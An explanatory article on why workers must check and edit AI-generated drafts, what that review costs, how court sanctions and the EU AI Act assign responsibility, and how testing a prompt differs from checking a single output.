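# Checking and editing AI drafts at work: why people must do it, what it costs, and how systems can reduce the effort

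## What overseeing an AI draft involves

Many office workers now ask a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, for the first version of a report, message, piece of code or set of notes. They check it for mistakes, fix what they find and send the result on under their own name. A *draft* is what the model produces before a person accepts it. *Oversight* means that a person checks and corrects particular AI outputs, accepts or rejects them, and is responsible for the result. *Checking*, or verification, means looking for defects. A *defect* is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, an invented source or a missing caveat. The *review burden* is the time and mental effort that checking and correcting take.

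The difficulty starts with how a model writes. In training, it picks up the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. It then uses the request and any attached documents to produce a reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before. Spelling, grammar and the usual layout of an earnings summary follow strong patterns, so the model nearly always gets them right. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so it is more likely to get them wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from that training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. The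 guesses also tend to be specific, such as an exact date when the model has grounds only for "sometime in autumn".

Giving a model a company's accounts reduces how much it has to recall, but it still has to pick one number out of hundreds, and a sentence with a number from the wrong column reads just as well as the correct one. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, writes in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay on the Kansas Press Association's site, that AI presents good and bad work "in the same confident voice".

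### One brief, from request to hand-over

Suppose a manager asks an analyst for a one-page brief on three listed companies, giving each one's revenue, net income and operating margin (operating income divided by revenue). All nine figures are in the companies' official filings or can be calculated from them. Doing the job by hand takes 90 minutes. A model can return a tidy page in a minute or two, and the analyst's work then becomes checking and editing it.

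Overseeing an AI draft begins with writing the request. The analyst knows what the brief is for, but the model has only the words in the prompt. "Last year's revenue" could mean revenue for the calendar year or for each company's own financial year, and "operating margin" could be the figure under standard accounting rules or an "adjusted" one that management prefers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, who kept finding that the system missed what seemed obvious to them. One said they had about 15 seconds to write a prompt.

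Mistakes in the request are hard to catch because the draft can follow the request exactly and still be wrong. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI systems reviewed finished tasks that each contained an error. In one task, the prompt had swapped two groups of news articles, so the irrelevant ones went to the team's chat channel. Six participants reviewed this task with only the chat interface, and one of them noticed the error.

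The user then waits for the draft, which takes longer for bigger jobs than for a one-page brief. People do other things in the meantime. One of the 12 users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding system worked in the background. That's a sensible use of the time, but an analyst who waits for a brief doesn't see which filing each number came from or which similar-looking numbers sat next to it, as they would if they built the brief by hand.

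A reviewer who only reads the draft can catch gaps and absurdities, such as a missing company, a loss described as growth, or a margin of 140%, but can't tell that 12.4% should have been 14.2%. Recalculating from the figures in the brief doesn't help much either. The reviewer can check the net margin by dividing net income by revenue, but can't check the operating margin because the brief doesn't include operating income.

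*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real test of this situation. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos on 30 companies from official filings, and an automated pipeline compared 77,272 claims in the memos with those filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system. Yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim, and nothing in the text showed which claims were contradicted.

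No figure is marked as doubtful, so the analyst has to decide what to check. Knowing the common errors helps. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos against their sources found events from the wrong period, growth figures with the wrong sign or size, numbers from the neighbouring row of a table, and related concepts treated as the same, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. Comparisons between companies add to the risk. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier on questions about US company filings. Accuracy fell by 14.35% when the questions moved from a single document to comparisons between companies.

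Omissions need checking too. One memo on the retailer Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three separate sections, although the figure in the earnings release was 0.8%. Checking also has no natural stopping point. Feigh points out that people generally know when they have finished making something, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error to find. Some organisations leave less of the decision about how much to check to the individual. They use *routing*, which means deciding by rule or score which outputs go to a person for review.

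Finding the source takes longer than it sounds because the checker must match more than the number. The pipeline of Luo and colleagues accepted a number from a filing as evidence only after matching the company, reporting period, definition of the metric, accounting basis, scope, units and version of the document. A person has to match the same details by eye, since a revenue figure can agree with the filing to the last digit and still cover the wrong period because it comes from the nine-month column. Careful reviewers also disagree over these matches. People who re-examined 200 of the pipeline's "contradicted" labels upheld 188, and most of the disputes concerned the period, the definition or whether the evidence was strong enough.

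People seem to catch more errors when they check a second source. In the sessions that Wu and colleagues recorded, participants who inspected only the final output judged it correctly in 1 of 10 cases, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, did so in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own methods, so some of the gap may exist because more careful people chose to compare sources. Every task contained an error, so the sessions didn't measure how often people see errors in correct output.

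Once the analyst finds a defect, they can *correct* it by editing the draft, prompting the model again or redoing the work. The software engineering students in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) also asked the model for clarification and sometimes rejected an output. If one margin in the brief is wrong, typing over it takes seconds and leaves the other eight figures unchanged. A new prompt makes more sense when a fault affects the whole page, such as the wrong year for all three companies.

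But a new draft can differ from the last one anywhere. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to review everything again after each regeneration, because a fix in one place might have brought unnecessary changes in others. Even after an edit by hand, the rest of the draft needs checking. If the corrected margin lifts one company above another, the sentence naming the most profitable of the three may now be false.

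Finally, the analyst accepts the page and sends it. The analyst knows which of the nine figures someone compared with a filing, but the manager can't tell from the page. A defect still present at hand-over is called an *escaped defect*. *Over-reliance* means accepting output that one should have corrected or rejected. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, distinguish this from settling for a correct but mediocre answer, which can also come from not thinking hard enough.

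### Minutes saved and errors passed on

Suppose two analysts receive the same draft. Both spend five minutes writing the request and reading the draft. The first then compares all nine figures with the filings, at five minutes each, and finishes in 50 minutes. The second sends the draft without checking the figures. On a timesheet, the first has saved 40 minutes and the second 85, so the second looks more than twice as productive.

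If each figure has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, in the middle of the range that Luo and colleagues measured, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the brief's nine figures is wrong is 1 − 0.985⁹, or about 13%. This is the *error rate* (q) for this kind of task, the share of the model's drafts that contain a defect. Estimating q by running a prompt or model on a sample of inputs is called *prompt-level evaluation*. It is a different job from finding the defect in a particular brief.

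The 13% is a rough estimate. One system's real memos had 63 claims each, and 1.77% of those claims were contradicted. If the errors were independent, about 68% of the memos would contain at least one, but only 37% did because the errors clustered. On the other hand, each of those memos covered a single company, and comparing three is harder.

Over a hundred briefs, then, the quick analyst gains an extra 75 hours and sends out about 13 pages with a wrong number, which someone else deals with. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey in which 40% of US workers said they had received polished but empty AI content from colleagues in the past month, with each instance taking almost two hours to resolve. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* gives the sample as 1,150 full-time employees and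 says the effect is to push the work of checking onto someone else.

A brief with one wrong figure isn't quite the same as an empty report, and the two hours are recipients' own estimate. Still, at two hours each, 13 bad briefs would take 26 hours of colleagues' time, well short of the 75 saved, so the quick analyst still saves time overall. But if nobody catches a wrong number and the manager acts on it, the damage could outweigh that saving. How much checking is justified depends on the size of that damage and the effort each check takes.

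Recording only the writer's time can't show whether using AI saves time overall. *AI Debt*, a preprint on the burdens that AI users leave for others, therefore argues for measuring the whole workflow. The whole workflow also matters when someone works alone. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 36 graduate student workers, concludes that a model saves time only where prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the old way of working. One student stopped using models to find research papers because sifting out the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones.

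### Facts, fitness and style

Checking the brief involves more than comparing its nine numbers with the three filings. Even if every number matches, the brief could be useless because the manager wanted the latest quarter, or because one company's net income includes the sale of a factory and the brief doesn't mention it. To catch these problems, the checker has to know what decision the brief will inform. The brief could also be accurate and useful but written in a tone too gushing for anyone in the department to sign it.

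Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they use AI at work, and their answers covered all three concerns. On facts, 114 people described comparing output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the references a model had cited. One nurse checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Fitness came up in the 77 answers about subjective standards, such as whether a suggestion would work in a care service with a limited budget, and in some of the 36 about keeping only part of an output. An auditor who had a model summarise her past work had to consider whether the regulations it mentioned applied in her country. Forty-five people described editing style; one removed the words "groundbreaking and fundamental" from a scientific abstract.

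The largest group, 125 people, tested output against explicit criteria. This category combines two kinds of checks, whether code runs and whether a text meets a client's requirements. All these counts come from free-text answers, so they reflect what people thought to mention and may not match how often they do it.

The three kinds of checking can fall to different people. A junior colleague with the filings open can verify revenue without knowing why the manager asked for the brief. The manager can quickly see that the brief answers the wrong question, but can't tell from reading it that a margin is off by two points. Style is the easiest to work on because it requires only the draft. An analyst can therefore spend ten minutes improving sentences and feel that they have reviewed the draft properly without opening any filings.

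### When the output is finished work

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Work Agents* (2026) lists documents, spreadsheets, code, updated business records, sent messages and completed processes among the possible outcomes. An agent doing the analyst's job might download the filings, fill in a spreadsheet, compute the margins and email the brief to the manager. The analyst would then have to check whether the agent opened the right filings, whether the formulas are correct and who received the email.

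Reviewers often can't answer such questions from the finished product. In one task set by Wu and colleagues, an agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates, so it added everything. None of the five participants who worked from the chat interface caught the error. According to *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), available spreadsheet agents give users little way to tell what the agent decided or why.

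Oversight of agents therefore starts earlier. Before letting an agent run, the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues set limits, in one case a list of things it must never delete, and worked out plans with it. They rarely watched it work, and they talked most about reviewing the result afterwards. For the three-company brief, the most important limit is probably on whether the agent can send email. An analyst can fix a wrong margin in a draft before anyone else sees it, but not once the agent has emailed the page to the manager.

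## Why workers have to check and edit drafts

An analyst who uses AI to draft a brief on three companies has three reasons to check it. The draft may contain errors, the model lacks some of what the analyst knows about the job, and the analyst is responsible for the brief. A better model would affect each reason differently. Even if the model got every number right, it could still write a brief the manager can't use, and the manager would still complain to the analyst.

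### Errors that remain

Even rare errors affect many documents when each document contains many claims, as the investment memos showed. Suppose a new model reduces the chance that any given figure is wrong from 1.5% to 0.15%. The chance of at least one wrong figure in the brief with nine figures then drops from 13% to 1.3%. For a memo with 63 claims, the chance of at least one error would still be about 9% if the errors were independent.

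Performance also varies by task. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, tried seven models on five tasks in requirements engineering, the work of establishing what software has to do. Two large models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, linked items across project documents and explained the links. Five small, older models sorted user feedback and wrote specifications. Results ranged from moderate to high depending on the task, and no model was consistently the best. Because the large and small models did different tasks, it's unclear how much of the difference between their results came from the tasks and how much from the models. Still, a model's good results on one kind of work are weak evidence that it will do well on another.

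Some errors in academic papers get past authors and reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a figure that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably invented. This figure covers only errors that remained after review. A model's own error rate could be higher or lower, because the figure leaves out invented references that authors removed and includes papers whose authors never used a model.

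Error rates are even harder to calculate from court records. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that US judges have sanctioned lawyers in dozens of cases over AI-assisted work they hadn't fully checked. But those cases include only filings in which someone noticed a problem, so they don't show how many AI-drafted briefs had sound citations.

Some tasks, by contrast, have almost nothing to get wrong. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who often use AI. Several reserved it for requests with no single correct answer, such as brainstorming or finding another way to explain a familiar topic. One had a model write a riddle for a Valentine's card. A physician who had stored hundreds of pages of personal writing in ChatGPT used it to answer a department's Instagram interview and changed very little. If errors were the only reason to check, people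 could send work like this after a quick read.

### What the model doesn't know

Suppose all nine figures in the brief match the filings. The department's last brief on these companies used adjusted operating margins, and this one uses margins under standard accounting rules. Both are correct, but a manager who compares the two briefs will see a fall in profitability that never happened. Or suppose the manager is about to meet the finance chief of one of the companies and needs to know why its margin slipped. Two thirds of the brief is then irrelevant. The filings don't show which margins the department usually uses or what the manager needs for the meeting.

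The interviews by Moss and colleagues include real examples of this problem. The physician writes instructions for patients at a fifth- to eighth-grade reading level, but writes hospital summaries for other doctors in formal technical language. Even when the facts are the same, a good draft of one is unusable as the other. A corporate research analyst asked for doctors who had worked in nuclear medicine in Canada, decade by decade. The results included many physicists who had the title "doctor" but weren't medical doctors. In both cases, someone who knew the purpose of the request would have seen the difference at once.

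Sometimes the person supplies the missing detail and tries again. When a radiologist asked about a middle-aged man and got suggestions of children's diseases, telling the model about the mismatch often produced a more reasonable list of possible diagnoses. The radiologist looked those up in a medical reference tool before relying on them, and said that such errors didn't happen too often. The research analyst, who writes a newsletter that needs two or three sentences on each story, asks the model for eight and cuts them down based on what the newsletter's readers need.

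Moss and colleagues describe two problems that can arise when a model is given more background, such as old documents, past conversations and calendar entries. In what they call *context rot*, stored information goes out of date or gets separated from the circumstances that made it relevant. For example, a biologist had told ChatGPT that a certain technique could be the best choice for one experiment, and it kept recommending that technique when the biologist asked for new ideas. In *context collapse*, information from separate parts of someone's life or work gets mixed together. This is a risk for a lawyer who may hold very similar documents for two clients but has to keep their matters apart.

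Fifteen interviews can't show how often missing context spoils a draft. The researchers chose frequent users from 235 people who answered a recruitment notice, and people who had given up on AI would probably have reported worse experiences. The interviews contained 28 mentions of output that suited the situation and 10 mentions of trouble. These are counts of remarks, not drafts, but they don't suggest that the output was usually unsuitable.

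The study is more useful for its argument about context. Developers tend to treat context as data that a system can collect, but Moss and colleagues argue that people also create it as they work together, so it can change when someone new joins a conversation. For the brief, both views are partly right. A model with access to the department's earlier briefs could pick up the adjusted margins, but not a remark the manager made in the corridor an hour ago, unless somebody wrote it down.

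### What the rules ask of people

US lawyers have some of the most explicit guidance on checking AI output. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tool well enough to use it competently, protect clients' confidential information, supervise colleagues who use AI and make sure what they tell a court is accurate. The opinion is advisory; states and courts set the binding rules.

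Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. A product made specifically for legal practice, or a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Mississippi's bar has copied that passage word for word. A critic writing in the National Law Review calls the guidance wrong. Relying on experience does have a weakness, because a lawyer who has checked fifty sound citations from a tool has learned something about how often it errs but still doesn't know whether the fifty-first case exists.

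The European Union's AI Act instead attaches duties to particular uses of AI, which it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can monitor how they operate, notice and deal with anomalies, override the output and stop the system. It also calls for the people overseeing a system to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to follow the builder's instructions, monitor the system in operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

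These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the law's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last revised in October 2026. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that builders would follow. The 2026 amendment moved the dates but left the human-oversight duties for Annex III systems unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

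Most office drafting falls outside Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants is covered, but a model that drafts meeting notes, marketing copy or a brief on three listed companies normally isn't. Legal work is also mostly outside, because the justice category covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, not systems that help law firms write to judges.

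The AI Act also covers some ordinary writing under a separate disclosure rule, Article 50. Since August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For internal work such as the brief, the analyst's responsibility comes from the job and from whatever the employer has promised its clients.

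### Five signatures and no check

A patent case in Kansas shows what this responsibility can mean. Lexos Media IP had sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the image of a website's cursor. On 7 July 2025, its lawyers filed two briefs, which five of them signed. One of the lawyers had used AI and put its inaccurate material into the documents. According to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly, the errors included a nonexistent lawsuit against the city of Topeka, invented quotations from judges, and real cases cited for the opposite of what they had decided.

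Any of the other four lawyers could have caught the problem. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes what each did. Two signed the documents without reading them. Another had helped draft them and, in the judge's view, would have found the errors by making a reasonable inquiry. The local lawyer in Kansas read them but didn't check the citations, even though he had found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case.

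In December 2025 the court ordered all five lawyers to explain themselves, and each submitted a declaration with Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026). On 2 February 2026 Judge Julie Robinson held that all five had violated Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as Thyagarajan reported for the legal news site Bar and Bench. The rule requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into whether existing law supports what they file. Only one of the five had used AI, but that did not change the finding. The fines totalled $12,000, according to The Law Reporters' *AI-generated 'Hallucinations' in Patent Case* (2026), with individual fines from $1,000 to $5,000.

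The errors in the Lexos briefs needed different kinds of checking. A search for the case name exposes an invented lawsuit. An invented quotation takes longer to find because someone has to open the decision and look for the words. Someone has to read and understand a real decision to discover that the court ruled the opposite of what the brief claims.

Correcting only the most visible error in a draft can leave the others in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which opposing lawyers complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The lawyer responsible for the brief filed a corrected version the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

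In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologised to a court for a motion containing about 42 inaccuracies, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. A second review had missed the errors. The firm had AI policies, which its staff hadn't followed, and a separate procedure for reviewing citations. The opposing law firm found the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Requiring a review doesn't ensure that it works, and even qualified reviewers miss errors for reasons that have little to do with effort.

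Penalties vary with the lawyer's conduct as well as with the errors. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after she used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief and didn't verify it. The court also found that she hadn't been forthcoming when it asked for an explanation. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that the judge in a New York trademark case decided to enter default judgment against a company, whatever the merits of its defence, because its lawyer had repeatedly filed false AI-generated citations.

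Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers for not checking their opponents' citations. A Minneapolis court called one such failure "troubling" after the citations turned out to be fictional, according to the ABA Journal. It didn't sanction the lawyer, because he hadn't cited any false cases himself. But if more courts come to expect this checking, one side's unchecked draft will create work for the other side too.

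### Responsibility without control

A local lawyer in a recent Delaware case told the court that he had received an AI-assisted brief at the last minute, which left him little chance to check it properly, but he took responsibility for its errors anyway. The magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had violated professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

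In 1985, the cognitive engineer David Woods used the term *responsibility-authority double bind* for situations in which automation exercises practical authority over a piece of work but a person remains responsible for it. In her November 2026 essay on the Kansas Press Association's site, Karen Feigh applies the idea to generative AI. She describes the burden of checking as the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that someone has partly delegated to a system while remaining responsible for the result.

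When the analyst builds the brief by hand, the same person chooses each figure and answers for it. A model's draft arrives with choices already made, such as which revenue line to use and which year counts as last year. An analyst who sends the page unread is responsible for choices they haven't examined. Redoing the page from the filings restores full control but takes the original 90 minutes. Checking the draft takes less time and restores some control, depending on how many of the choices the analyst can see and reverse. Feigh compares the job to supervising a very fast and polished intern who bears no responsibility for the consequences, whereas a human intern has a reputation to lose.

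Workers are in a harder position when their employer holds them responsible for drafts but sets deadlines that assume the drafts need no checking. Naito links this to Elish's older idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a system without meaningful control over it. Feigh argues that workers who remain accountable must also get the time, training and authority to verify what they send. Article 26 mentions training and authority but not time, although an organisation could hardly provide the "necessary support" without it.

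People who use AI for their own legal problems are worse placed than employees to catch bad advice or recover from it. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 accounts on Reddit and found that a minority described verifying the advice, for instance by comparing several models. Most didn't mention verification, though some of those people may have checked. A client can hold a lawyer liable for bad advice, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice bears the loss and often lacks the training to judge what it tells them.

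### If models keep improving

Models have improved quickly, so it is reasonable to expect that routine review will become unnecessary, much as few people now check a spreadsheet's addition. This objection is strongest against the first reason for checking, that drafts contain errors. If models make few enough errors, checking every draft will take more effort than it saves.

Naito replies that higher accuracy never brings the error rate to zero and can increase the amount of material people produce. In Naito's model, the number of undetected errors is *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* is the chance that an output contains an error, and *d* is the chance that a reviewer detects it. Suppose a department sends out 100 briefs a month, 13 of the drafts contain a wrong figure, and checkers catch four out of five of those, so between two and three faulty briefs get through.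 If the model made a tenth as many errors and nobody checked the drafts, about one faulty brief would get through. But if faster drafting led the department to send out 300 unchecked briefs a month, about four faulty ones would get through, more than with the original model and checking.

So the reply depends on volume, and Naito limits it to fields where anyone can submit work, errors can do severe harm and no mechanical check can establish what is correct. Patent offices are an example. Japan's received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A department that decides how many briefs to write controls its own volume, and it can use a filing to confirm whether a revenue figure is right. The objection may well prove correct for the nine figures.

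A more capable model with access to the department's files would only partly solve the problem of missing context. It would make fewer mistakes about house style and might ask which margin the manager prefers, but it still couldn't use information nobody had given it. Someone who knows why the manager wants the brief would have to check the draft, though perhaps for one minute instead of forty-five.

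Better models can reduce how much checking an analyst is required to do. Rule 11 requires a *reasonable* inquiry, and Opinion 512 already allows less checking where experience with a tool justifies it. As tools become more reliable, professional bodies and employers may accept lighter checks. The person who signs would still be responsible for the remaining errors, unless the law changed or the model's supplier agreed to pay for them.

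## How checking an output differs from testing a prompt

An employer that wants to allow lighter checks needs evidence that the model's drafts are good enough. That evidence usually comes from testing the prompt, which helps predict how many future drafts will be wrong but not which ones.

### How a prompt test works

To test its prompt for three-company briefs, the department first collects inputs, say 200 sets of three companies with their filings. A person then has to work out the nine correct figures for each set. The tester runs the prompt on every set, scores each brief against those figures and reports the share that passed.

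Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says a team can start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. Each task should be clear enough for two experts to reach the same verdict independently. The guide also recommends running each task several times, because a model's output varies between runs.

Code, people or another model can do the scoring. Code suits the nine figures, although a crude program might fail a correct brief for giving revenue in billions when the answer key uses millions. People can judge whether the brief should have mentioned the sale of a factory, but they are slow and expensive. A second model can read free text cheaply, but it may not apply the criteria it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on health conversations that reversed the scoring criterion and left the answers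 unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped in the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% in the pairs with Llama (both are families of open models).

Many teams that build AI products still read outputs themselves. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues interviewed eight people who worked with or developed such systems, including doctors and start-up founders. All eight inspected outputs by hand. Some compared two or three at a time, and one read a thousand on paper. They all also said automatic evaluations weren't useful for developing their applications. Several had looked for a link between benchmark scores and the model that worked best for them, and found none.

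Those interviews are from the early years of these products, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. But van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, heard something similar from 19 practitioners in 2025. Thirteen had tried automated tests, yet the group still relied heavily on developers' intuition, users' feedback and experts' opinions. Twelve began with "vibe checks", informal trials to see how the system behaves.

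The founder who read a thousand outputs was choosing a model rather than overseeing its use, so a bad page counted against the model that wrote it and nobody had to correct the page.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose 5% of the test briefs contain a defect, and the department then produces 200 real ones. About ten of those will be defective. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of harmful responses the same way, by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. This gives a total but doesn't identify which briefs are defective. If someone checks 20 of the 200 at random, they will find one defective brief on average, and the other nine will go out. To find all ten, the department has to check every brief or have another way to tell which ones are suspicious.

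The 5% is also uncertain, because ten defective briefs in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true error rate of roughly 3% to 9%. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for software engineering, asks evaluators to report how consistent a system is and how precise their estimate is, as well as the average. In its made-up example, one output scores 0.658 while the average over 100 is 0.328, so a team that tested only that output would overestimate the system's average score by a factor of two.

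Two tasks with the same average score can call for different kinds of checking. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their performance differed more between questions. Someone who knew which table problems were hard could check those first. Errors on the logic task were less tied to particular questions, so a checker would have more trouble deciding which answers to check first.

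An average doesn't show why the errors happened either. Van der Maden and colleagues use the term *results-actionability gap* for teams that have test results but can't tell whether the failures come from the prompt, the model or the step that finds documents for the model. The analyst, by contrast, can compare one wrong figure with the filing and often see that the number came from the nine-month column.

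### The two jobs side by side

| | Testing a prompt | Checking a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often are drafts like this wrong? | Is this draft wrong, and where? |
| Unit judged | A prompt and model, through a sample of outputs | One draft |
| Who judges | A developer or tester, often with code or a second model | The person who will answer for the draft, or a colleague |
| Timing | Before use, and again after a change | After each draft, before hand-over |
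| Standard | Written criteria that apply to every item | What this reader needs, including things nobody wrote down |
| Cost of a mistake | A wrong estimate | An escaped defect or wasted rework |

In a test, scoring mistakes can cancel out. A tester who passes one bad brief and fails one good one still gets the right average. If the analyst makes the same two mistakes when checking briefs for the manager, the manager receives a wrong figure and somebody redoes a page that was fine. Systematic mistakes in a test are more serious. If the answer key uses the wrong definition of operating margin, the average will mislead everyone who relies on it.

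Testing a prompt and checking an output use different standards because a test has to be repeatable. Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader will check. That is fair to the model, but it leaves out context that was never written down, such as a manager's passing remark. A fixed standard can also fail good work. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was handling a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An airline employee overseeing a real booking would have to decide whether the airline wanted anyone to use that loophole.

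### What 200 clean briefs prove

If someone audits 200 briefs and finds nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This figure comes from a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*k* after *k* clean audits.

To derive the rule, let *q* be the error rate and assume that errors in different briefs are independent. The chance that one brief is clean is 1 − *q*, so the chance that all *k* are clean is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The rule excludes any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest remaining rate satisfies

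(1 − *q*)ᵏ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *k* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *kq* ≈ 3 and *q* ≈ 3/*k*.

With 200 clean briefs, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. The true rate may be much lower, but the audit can't show that. If the rate is 1.5% and the department stops checking, about three of the next 200 briefs will be wrong. For a lawyer who has checked fifty citations from a tool and found no errors, the limit is about 6%.

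Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit it to Hanley and recommend it for samples of more than 30.

Ruling out even low error rates takes a lot of work. At 45 minutes a brief, auditing 200 briefs takes 150 hours and, if all are clean, rules out error rates above 1.5%. Finding one bad brief among the 200 raises that limit to about 2.4%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the department would need 3,000 clean briefs and 2,250 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

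The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every defective brief. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thorough its detection methods were. If auditors catch only a share *d* of the defective briefs, the limit becomes 3/(*kd*). After 200 apparently clean briefs, auditors who catch four out of five defective ones can rule out only rates above 1.9%, and those who catch half can rule out only rates above 3%.

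The audited briefs also have to resemble later ones. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Similarly, 200 clean briefs about American retailers are weak evidence that a brief on three European banks is correct, because the banks' accounts have a different layout and use different terms.

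### When the inputs or the model change

A department can notice when it starts covering banks, but it may not notice when the model changes. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals may not always know when a supplier updates a model. A partial remedy is to regularly run a fixed set of tasks that the system already handles well, which Anthropic calls a regression evaluation. The pass rate should stay near 100%, so a fall suggests that something has broken. Rules for routing drafts to reviewers also need retesting, because their results can vary with the system's configuration.

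A score can also change while the system under test stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines tests in which a model acts as the judge and either the model or its instructions change. In one case, the new instructions are to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. A team that sees its score fall could rescore some old outputs with the current judge to find out whether the outputs got worse or the scoring changed.

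Rare errors are hard to spot in any single task. Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose *capability-based monitoring*, which groups tasks by the ability they rely on, such as summarising, and looks at their errors together. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to write summaries of hospital stays, consultation notes and discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out of each kind of document, but too rarely to reveal a pattern. By pooling the cases, the hospital finds that the omissions happen when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes the problem in all three tasks by shortening the input.

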